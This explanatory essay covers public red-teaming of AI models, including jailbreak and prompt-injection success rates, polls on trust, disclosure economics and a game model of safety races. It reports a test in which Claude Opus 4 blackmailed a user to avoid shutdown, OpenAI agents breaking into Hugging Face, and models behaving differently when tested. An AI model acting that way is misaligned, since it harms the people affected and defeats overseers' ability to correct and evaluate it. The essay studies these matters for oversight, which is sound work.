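Repeated measurements mostly show that newer models take longer to break than older ones. This suggests that developers are doing more than patching individual flaws, since attackers would otherwise find new flaws about as quickly as before. In December 2025, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

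Prompt injection has become harder too. In the Gray Swan test that Anthropic used to compare Opus 5 with its rivals, attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0% against Opus 5. In the Injection Arena replays, 45% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because contestants developed 344 of the 2,679 attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked on the older model, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 37% of the time on that model and at most 18% on the newer one. Google therefore cut the success rate by at least about half.

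Google's progress seems to have continued. In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models ranked highest for resistance to prompt injection on Gray Swan's tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A year earlier, a Google model had come last in the Arena. The rate for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on the same tracker was 94.3%, so not every developer has made the same progress.

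Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, described the same trend to Kahn. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, attackers often broke models from Chinese open-source developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could take many hours, but clever attackers could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson thinks developers have since made their models much more robust.

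He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. The best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers. A shortage can't explain Google's improvement in the replays, because both models faced the same attacks.

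Progress against one kind of attack may also be weak evidence of progress against another. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, in which an attacker can rephrase a request after each refusal. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 3.6% of the time with single messages and 16.2% in conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.3%. Cisco sells AI security products, and it tested the models without the protections that finished products add. Still, the success rate was higher in conversations for most of the models, and real attackers try again after a refusal.

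### Is it security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and co-authors examined six exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON event and OpenAI's testing of GPT-4. They found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, what it should cover or what should happen to the results. They also brought the phrase "security theatre" into the debate, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but thought that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre.

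Interviews with practitioners support part of this complaint. In *Organization Matters* (2025), eleven interviewees said red-teaming starts only after the software has been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. One interviewee mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides. A serious finding that late can mean expensive rework, so the company has a strong incentive to fix whatever is quick to fix and release the product anyway.

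A fair test of whether public red-teaming is theatre is whether a bad result could have changed what the developer did. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and Amazon's report on Fable 5 clearly meet this standard, since OpenAI changed its product within a day and Amazon's report led to a new classifier. The 2023 DEF CON event comes much closer to theatre. Companies received the data and may well have used it, but outsiders couldn't tell which developer's model a result came from or which developers had fixed their flaws. The later Gray Swan contests are better because they name models and recur, so anyone can see when a company's next model is no harder to break.

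A developer can take part in contests and still be vulnerable to publicly known attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and tried them on four leading models in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000 of attempts.

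FAR.AI's result weakens the claim that red-teaming is only for show, because two developers had evidently defended their models against techniques that still worked on the other two. It is also the critics' best example, because more than a year after Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 agent challenge, an outsider could still unlock a whole category of dangerous requests on a Google model for less than $300.

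## Does public testing make people trust a developer?

Trust is what people believe about a developer, while trustworthiness is whatever would make that belief correct. The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew this distinction in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and in a 2013 talk. She thinks the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than to trust more in general, since trusting a fraud does them no good. To do that, they need usable evidence of whether someone is competent, honest and reliable. She also thinks that making yourself vulnerable to others is good evidence of trustworthiness, as a shop does when it takes back anything a customer doesn't like. A company does something similar when it invites strangers to break its product and lets them talk about the results.

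How much people trust something can differ from how trustworthy it is. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe, but the share of Americans who agreed had fallen to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. Most people cannot judge scientific trials, so their trust depends partly on confidence in the institutions that run and regulate them. Red-teaming has the same problem, because few people know whether a 2% attack success rate is good.

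Suppose the museum puts up a sign saying that twenty students tried to trick its chatbot, three succeeded and the museum has fixed the flaw. Some visitors will be glad that somebody checked. Others will learn that people can trick the chatbot. If the fix doesn't work, the visitors who felt reassured will have trusted the museum too much.

### Whom do people want to test AI?

Pollsters have often asked Americans who should check AI systems, and most want outsiders involved. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national competition. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll, taken shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)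 covers a poll from late September. The sample and dates for that poll come from a Korean news report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. In the largest study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), more than half of respondents were unwilling to trust AI, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

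| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Should companies have to disclose safety-test results? Should they have to accept independent review before deployment? | 89% in favour of each |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% in favour |
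| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, from November 2024 | Would you be more willing to trust an AI system if "it is assured by an independent third party"? | 74% agreed |

Support for outside checks was already close to 90% in June, so the hacking incidents of summer 2026 had little room to increase it. General opinion of AI didn't change much. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in a spring poll of 1,397 adults described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But people had little confidence in the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing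 enough*.

Wanting independent tests is different from trusting a company that has had them. The KPMG question comes closest to measuring that trust, but its result is less encouraging than it looks. Respondents rated eight safeguards, and independent assurance came last, behind clear accountability when something goes wrong, which scored 82%, and a right to keep one's data out of the system, which scored 86%. Perhaps respondents wondered who the third party would be and who would pay it. They were also predicting their own reactions to an unnamed system, and such predictions are often wrong.

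Results also depend heavily on wording. Fathom's *New Poll* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to lead the transition to AI and 61% trusted tech companies, but only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may think of the makers of their phones when asked about "tech companies" and of a few famous billionaires when asked about "leaders of AI companies". Fathom promotes independent verification of AI and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so both have an interest in their results. In the institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies people wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and national regulators. Gallup has less of a stake in the answer, and its respondents also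 preferred independent experts.

### Do developers that publish more earn more trust?

Polls show little sign that publishing attack results earns a developer much public trust. If it did, Anthropic should poll well, because it publishes more detailed results than its main rivals. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reported on a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters. Asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively.

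The polls also disagree about the companies' leaders. In the Veleonis survey, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had a net rating of −3, Anthropic's Dario Amodei −33 and Sam Altman −51. Three months later, CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted AI leaders to handle the technology responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei and about 70% distrusted Altman, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Test results probably have little to do with these ratings, because most people have never read a system card, though they do know Microsoft's software.

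Trust also didn't rise steadily as public testing expanded from 2023 to 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Too much else changed for the trend to show whether testing helped, but any benefit was too small to prevent the latest fall.

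### Do seals and warnings change trust?

No randomized experiment appears to have tested whether public red-teaming makes people trust a developer. Such an experiment would show red-teaming results to some participants, chosen at random, and compare their trust with that of participants who didn't see them. This would separate the effect of the results from everything else that shapes opinion. The closest research concerns seals, certificates and warnings on AI products.

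Research on seals has produced mixed results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about privacy. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, which rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most for an AI system, but they understood verification seals less than any other kind.

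If published red-teaming works the same way, the tester's reputation will matter at least as much as the score. A good result from an organisation people have never heard of would do little to make them trust the developer. Few members of the public are likely to know METR or Gray Swan, though safety researchers know both well.

Labels may also help some products more than others. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews earlier research and finds similarly mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust, while several other labels had no effect. One study in the review proposed that labels can raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. By O'Neill's standard that would be a bad outcome, because people would gain trust only in the less trustworthy systems.

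A published failure is more like a warning label than a seal of approval. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three warnings. The mildest warning, which only disclosed that the system was an AI, had no detectable effect. The other two described the flattery or its effects on users, and both lowered trust slightly.

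The researchers measured the change with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Trust in the chatbot's morals fell by 0.18 with the warning about flattery and by 0.16 with the warning about its effects. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with either warning. Even the largest of these effects is small. With a *d* of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The researchers had decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.15 were too small to matter, and the drops in performance trust were below that level.

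The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. Outside the laboratory, too, people can use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's spring poll, 51% of Americans used AI for research, up from 37% about a year earlier, but only 21% trusted its information most of the time or almost always. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result may therefore lose some trust without losing many users. A good result could also raise trust without bringing in customers.

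These experiments are imperfect evidence because they measured trust in a product, usually while people were looking at it. A better experiment would measure trust in the company. It could tell one group that a developer had tested its model privately, a second that outsiders had found no serious flaws, and a third that outsiders had found a serious flaw and the developer had fixed it. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much trust a developer loses when people learn of a serious flaw, even one it has fixed. Nobody seems to know this, although developers' decisions about what to publish depend on it.

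### The people who do the testing

Taking part in a test might affect trust more than reading about one. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a collaboration between the Data & Society Research Institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues held 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that the events helped teach the public how to use AI models while staying alert to their failures.

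What people learn from public red-teaming can lower their trust and still be good for them. A participant who gets a chatbot to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem trusts it less afterwards, but her trust is better placed because she now has a good reason to check its maths.

Singh and colleagues were more critical of the relationship between participants and companies. At the events, the public could evaluate systems that companies had already built but had no say over systems still in development. The researchers ask whether red-teaming protects the public or companies use the public as a resource. They want testing to start from people's everyday experiences of harm and to happen early enough to influence a system's design. They also want it to examine both the model's replies and the organisation that builds the model.

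This criticism matters for trust because an invitation to find flaws can look like a request for free labour. A community that an AI system has already harmed may care more about compensation, or about whether the company should have built the system at all. The twenty-six interviews give a reason to doubt that participation builds trust by itself, though they can't show how many participants left with a better or worse opinion of the developers.

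### One result, several audiences

People can interpret the same failure differently, as the reaction to a 2025 Anthropic study shows. Researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had been trying to produce this behaviour and had repeatedly closed off milder options.

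Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he wanted to educate people about the risks by making the demonstration as shocking as possible. News coverage emphasised the blackmail and mostly left out how hard the researchers had worked to get it. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said it was easy to steer a model towards a result that would make headlines. A report from UK AISI criticised this field of testing for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Publishing the failure therefore alarmed some readers about AI and made others suspicious of the people testing it.

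Businesses that buy AI are probably easier than the general public to reassure with a bad test result, though no survey or experiment seems to have measured this. A buyer can plan around a known weakness. For example, a company that knows its email agent is vulnerable to hidden instructions can require an employee to approve every message before the agent sends it. Such a buyer may be safer choosing a developer that publishes a 3% failure rate than one that publishes nothing.

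Outside checks also affect who is held liable when something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a favourable audit could help a developer defend itself in court and suggest that someone else, such as the product's user, is to blame. That user might be a business that bought the model because of the audit, and the same audit could then be used against it in a lawsuit.

Governments use test results to decide whether companies are obeying the law and who is liable for an accident. They may also disagree with a developer about what a result means, as happened with Fable 5. Verasight ran its poll during the ban on that model and asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Anthropic had cited thousands of hours of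 outside testing the week before, but the public either hadn't heard about it or wasn't convinced.

### Why OpenAI's evaluators met with suspicion

OpenAI had a chance to rebuild trust after a bad summer when it announced its four outside evaluators in November 2026, but much of the reaction was hostile. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that many safety researchers saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to its staff.

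Three OpenAI safety employees had also recently lost their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Korbak had fallen out with the company, but he knew better than most critics what evaluators need.

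Safety researchers did not reject the evaluators, and Mowshowitz said people should be happy that the work was happening, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. He thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but he took the company's silence about Altman's earlier pledge as a sign that it was backing away from that pledge. The programme would probably have been better received if Altman had promised less in September.

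People also disagreed about why OpenAI had brought in the evaluators, and a safety measure earns less credit when it looks like a response to pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. California had sued OpenAI the same week, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI could tell federal officials that bringing in the evaluators fulfilled a promise, but doing so did not address a lawsuit about what had already happened.

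The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, was harsher still. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control over what the evaluators could see. It also criticised the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The researchers had disclosed that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than people, and Mother Jones cited this as evidence that the study was incomplete.

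The magazine described the study's limits correctly, which it could do because the researchers had been candid about them. That candour is a reason to trust the researchers by O'Neill's standard. But it also gave OpenAI's critics more material, and a developer that wants good publicity may prefer evaluators who admit less.

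## How much does a published test result prove?

A developer usually decides which of its test results to publish, so a reader has to judge both the published results and the ones that may be missing. Economists have studied the same problem in markets such as health care, education and finance, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Their best-known argument, an optimistic one, implies that good companies will publish their results and bad ones will find it hard to hide.

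### Why silence should count against a company

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who knows its own quality and can prove it for free will always do so, because sensible buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Dranove and Jin (2010) summarise the argument in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

Suppose the museum wants to buy a chatbot and five companies offer one. The chatbots' quality, measured by what each is worth to the museum, is 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The museum pays each company what it thinks the chatbot is worth. It can't tell silent companies apart, so it values each of their chatbots at the average for the silent group.

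If nobody publishes, the museum values every chatbot at 50. The best company can get 90 by publishing, so it does. The other four now average 40, so the company with 70 has a reason to publish too. Each time the best remaining company publishes, the average of the others falls, until only the worst company is left, and it gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

| Companies still silent | Value of staying silent | What the best of them gets by publishing | The same, if publishing costs 15 |
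|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |

The last column shows what happens when publishing costs 15, perhaps in staff time and bad headlines. The three best companies still publish. The company whose chatbot is worth 30 would keep only 15 if it published but gets 20 by staying silent, so it stays silent and the process stops there. The museum then pays too little for the chatbot worth 30 and too much for the one worth 10.

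In 1983 Robert Verrecchia analysed disclosure costs and found, as other economists have, that sellers publish only when their quality is above a threshold. The threshold depends partly on how suspicious buyers are. If the museum treated every silent company as a 10, the company with 30 would publish after all, because 15 is better than 10.

Dranove and Jin also report the economist Boyan Jovanovic's result that forcing every seller to publish wastes money when cost is the only reason some don't. This result applies poorly to AI safety, because an unsafe model can harm people who never bought it.

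### Why companies stay silent anyway

Unravelling also fails when buyers can't tell whether a company has any results to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with a bad result can then hide among companies that never ran the test.

Suppose ten companies offer chatbots, two at each of the five quality levels, and only one company in each pair has tested its product. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. If the tested companies at quality levels 30 and 10 also stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 41. The company at 30 is therefore better off staying silent, even if publishing is free.

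AI developers are in a similar position, because outsiders rarely know which private tests a company has run.

Sellers with the highest quality sometimes don't disclose their ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them either. A company with a strong reputation may feel that it has nothing to prove, so buyers would be wrong to assume that its silence means poor quality.

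Unravelling also requires buyers to notice and understand the results, but polls suggest that few people follow AI testing. It works best when quality can be measured on a single scale, but a model that resists direct attacks may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. Bad news can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some brands were less harmful than others. The developer of the model that is hardest to break might hesitate to publish its results for the same reason, because they would remind customers that attackers can break every model.

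If a government required companies to publish whatever they find, they might test less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a rule, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, and the seller can't prove that it never ran the test, so it may as well test and publish. If there is a rule and everyone obeys it, buyers can assume that a silent seller has no result, so a seller who would rather not know can skip the test. A drug company, for example, might study side effects less if it had to publish every finding.

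*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) presents a model in which voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and society gains from making sellers disclose. Shavell separates information that can raise something's value from information that only reveals its value in advance. Red-teaming can raise an AI model's value because the developer can fix what testers find, so a rule that discouraged it would do some harm.

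*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as AI companies usually do. Requiring companies to run the tests, as well as publish the results, would prevent them from avoiding the results by not testing.

### What a single pass is worth

Even a genuine result may prove little if the company picked it from several. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones, since testers miss some flaws. Of 100 models, 45 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones will pass. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that a model is safe after one pass is:

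0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

Now suppose the company may run three independent rounds and publish any pass. A safe model fails all three rounds only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and an unsafe model does so 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The company will therefore have a pass to publish for 99.9% of safe models and 78.4% of unsafe ones:

0.5 × 0.999 / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.784) ≈ 56%

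A reader who doesn't know about the extra rounds will put the chance that the model is safe at 69%, when the right figure is 56%. With ten rounds, more than 99% of unsafe models would pass at least once, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a published pass.

The full record would be far more useful, as the next table shows.

| Result of three rounds | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
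| Three passes | 92% |
| Two passes, one failure | 46% |
| One pass, two failures | 6% |
| Three failures | Under 1% |

A company with any of the first three records could truthfully announce that its model had passed an outside test. Unravelling would work here too, but only if buyers knew that three rounds had taken place. A company with three passes would then publish all of them, and a company that published only one would look as if it had failed the other two.

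A developer that hires several evaluators can bias the published evidence by releasing only the favourable results. According to Dranove and Jin, when sellers can shop around among raters and choose which ratings to disclose, published ratings can be too high on average even if every rater is unbiased. Even an honest evaluator's result can therefore mislead readers who don't know who else tested the model.

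Testing again after a repair is different because the model has changed. A developer that fails a test, fixes the flaw and then passes may well have made its model safer. But a fix that covers only the attacks in the test makes it easier for unsafe models to pass. If such fixes raised the pass rate of unsafe models from 40% to 80%, a model that passed once would have only a 53% chance of being safe. New attacks are therefore a better check on a repair than the old ones.

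### Los Angeles restaurant grades

Publishing comparable results can also change how companies behave. The best-known evidence comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later the county introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene inspection grade. The inspections were not new, but customers could now see the result in the window. Within a year, most of the county's cities required restaurants to display the cards.

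Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score, but afterwards an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This was important because more generous grading by inspectors could have raised scores without reducing illness.

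Later evidence has weakened the hospital finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replaced the original five years of hospital data with records from 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, and that admissions fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The original method showed nearly the same "effect" in Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades.

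In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen sharply compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain why admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994, four years before the cards were introduced.

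Without the hospital data, higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project describes earlier research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. But Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and research in San Francisco also suggests that customers respond to hygiene scores. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the scores on Yelp, a review website, reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second.

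The restaurant hygiene grades had advantages that most AI test results lack. One department graded every restaurant in the same format, and customers saw the grade as they were deciding where to eat. Inspectors came at random times, so a restaurant couldn't clean up just for the visit. An AI developer's system card reports tests that the developer chose, and few customers open it. Gray Swan's tracker is closer to a hygiene grade because it compares many companies' models on the same kinds of attack.

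Restaurant hygiene grades might lead to better hygiene even when the law doesn't require restaurants to display them. In some cities in Los Angeles County, displaying the grade card was voluntary for part of 1998, and Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores there rose almost as much as where it was mandatory. They warned that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected a mandate soon, which would have given them a reason to improve.

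### What companies could show for their White House promises

The promises that AI companies made to the White House give some idea of how much a developer loses by staying silent. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in 2024.

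The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. They accepted only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

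Eight of the 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, got credit for external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon got credit for red-teaming by their own staff but not by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area listed in the commitments. Companies did about as badly at encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The average score for that commitment, which included bug bounties, was 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.

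A zero means that the researchers found no evidence, not that the company did nothing. Most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, so outsiders face the problem that Dye described and can't tell a company that tested in private from one that didn't test. Some companies may also have released no new model powerful enough to fall under the red-teaming promise. Still, announcing that outsiders have tested a model takes very little effort. If half the signatories could go without announcing it, buyers and officials probably weren't treating silence as a bad sign.

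The total scores are less reliable than the answers to individual questions. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no such products. The scores are also too old to reflect the large contests of 2025 or the embedded evaluators of 2026. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did about each promise, for instance six months after making it. A missing report would then be much easier to interpret than a company's silence is now.

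### What makes a result informative

A test result is informative if safe models pass much more often than unsafe ones and readers would have heard about a failure. Whether a published result meets that standard depends mostly on what the developer and the evaluator agree to before testing starts.

They should settle the test, the pass mark and the number of rounds in advance, and publish that plan. Otherwise a developer can keep testing until it gets a pass, or decide afterwards that a failure was only a trial run. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The developer shouldn't see the attacks themselves beforehand, or it could train its model to resist only those.

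The developer should also agree to publication before anyone knows the result. In the example above, this agreement makes a pass worth 69% rather than 56%. A contract that lets the developer remove findings from the report can undo the benefit, because readers won't know whether the missing findings were bad.

Reports should name the model tested. The 2023 DEF CON results did not, so they couldn't help a museum choose a chatbot. When results are anonymous, people judge every company by the group's average, so the best developer gets no reward and the worst gets no penalty. Reports should also give the model's version and say which safeguards were switched on.

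Evaluators also need to state the limits of their work, including how long they had. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, so readers can give the result less weight.

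By the same arithmetic, if a rushed test passed 70% of unsafe models instead of 40%, a model that passed would have about a 56% chance of being safe, the same as with a pass picked from three full rounds.

A harder problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that this is making it impossible to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If unsafe models learned to pass as often as safe ones, a model with a 50% chance of being safe before the test would still have a 50% chance after passing it, even if the evaluator had chosen the test in advance and published everything.

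## When does competition raise safety, and when does it lower it?

A developer that tests carefully before a release usually loses time to a rival that doesn't. Whether competition punishes or rewards that care depends on what wins business. In a simple game, a small change in the rewards can reverse the outcome.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release rival models. Each can be careful (test thoroughly and fix what testers find) or fast (release at once). The table gives their profits, with A's first.

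| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken.

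Now suppose outsiders test both models and publish the results. If one developer has been careful and the other fast, some customers switch, which moves revenue *b* from the fast developer to the careful one.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1 + *b*, 4 − *b* |
| A is fast | 4 − *b*, 1 + *b* | 2, 2 |

Against a careful rival, A now earns 3 by being careful and 4 − *b* by going fast. Against a fast rival, it earns 1 + *b* by being careful and 2 by going fast. In both cases, being careful is better when *b* is greater than 1.

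If *b* is 2, for example, both developers are careful and earn 3 each. No customers switch, because the two models are equally safe. This makes a race to the top hard to spot in sales figures, since the threat of losing customers can keep developers careful even if none leave.

Tests don't always detect the difference. If they detect it with probability *p*, the fast developer expects to lose *p* × *b*, so being careful is more profitable only if *pb* is greater than 1. If tests detect the difference half the time, *b* must be above 2. If the fast developer can't lose more than the 4 it earns, tests that detect the difference a quarter of the time or less can't make being careful more profitable, however much customers value safety.

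Tests can also make the fast developer look like the careful one. If this happens with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*b* > 1. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, *b* has to be above about 3.3 instead of 2. Selective disclosure raises *q*, because a fast developer that publishes only its best result can look careful.

### Can developers slow down together?

Developers compete over many releases, so each can punish a rival that stops being careful. Suppose they play the original game, without outside tests, once a year. Both start out careful, and each goes fast forever once it sees that the other has done so. Let *δ* be what a profit of 1 next year is worth today. A developer that stays careful earns 3 every year, while one that cheats earns 4 in the first year and 2 in every year after that. Staying careful is at least as good if

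3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5.

If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheating developer earns 4 in both years, and *δ* has to be at least 0.71. Developers therefore need more patience to cooperate when they can't see each other's work.

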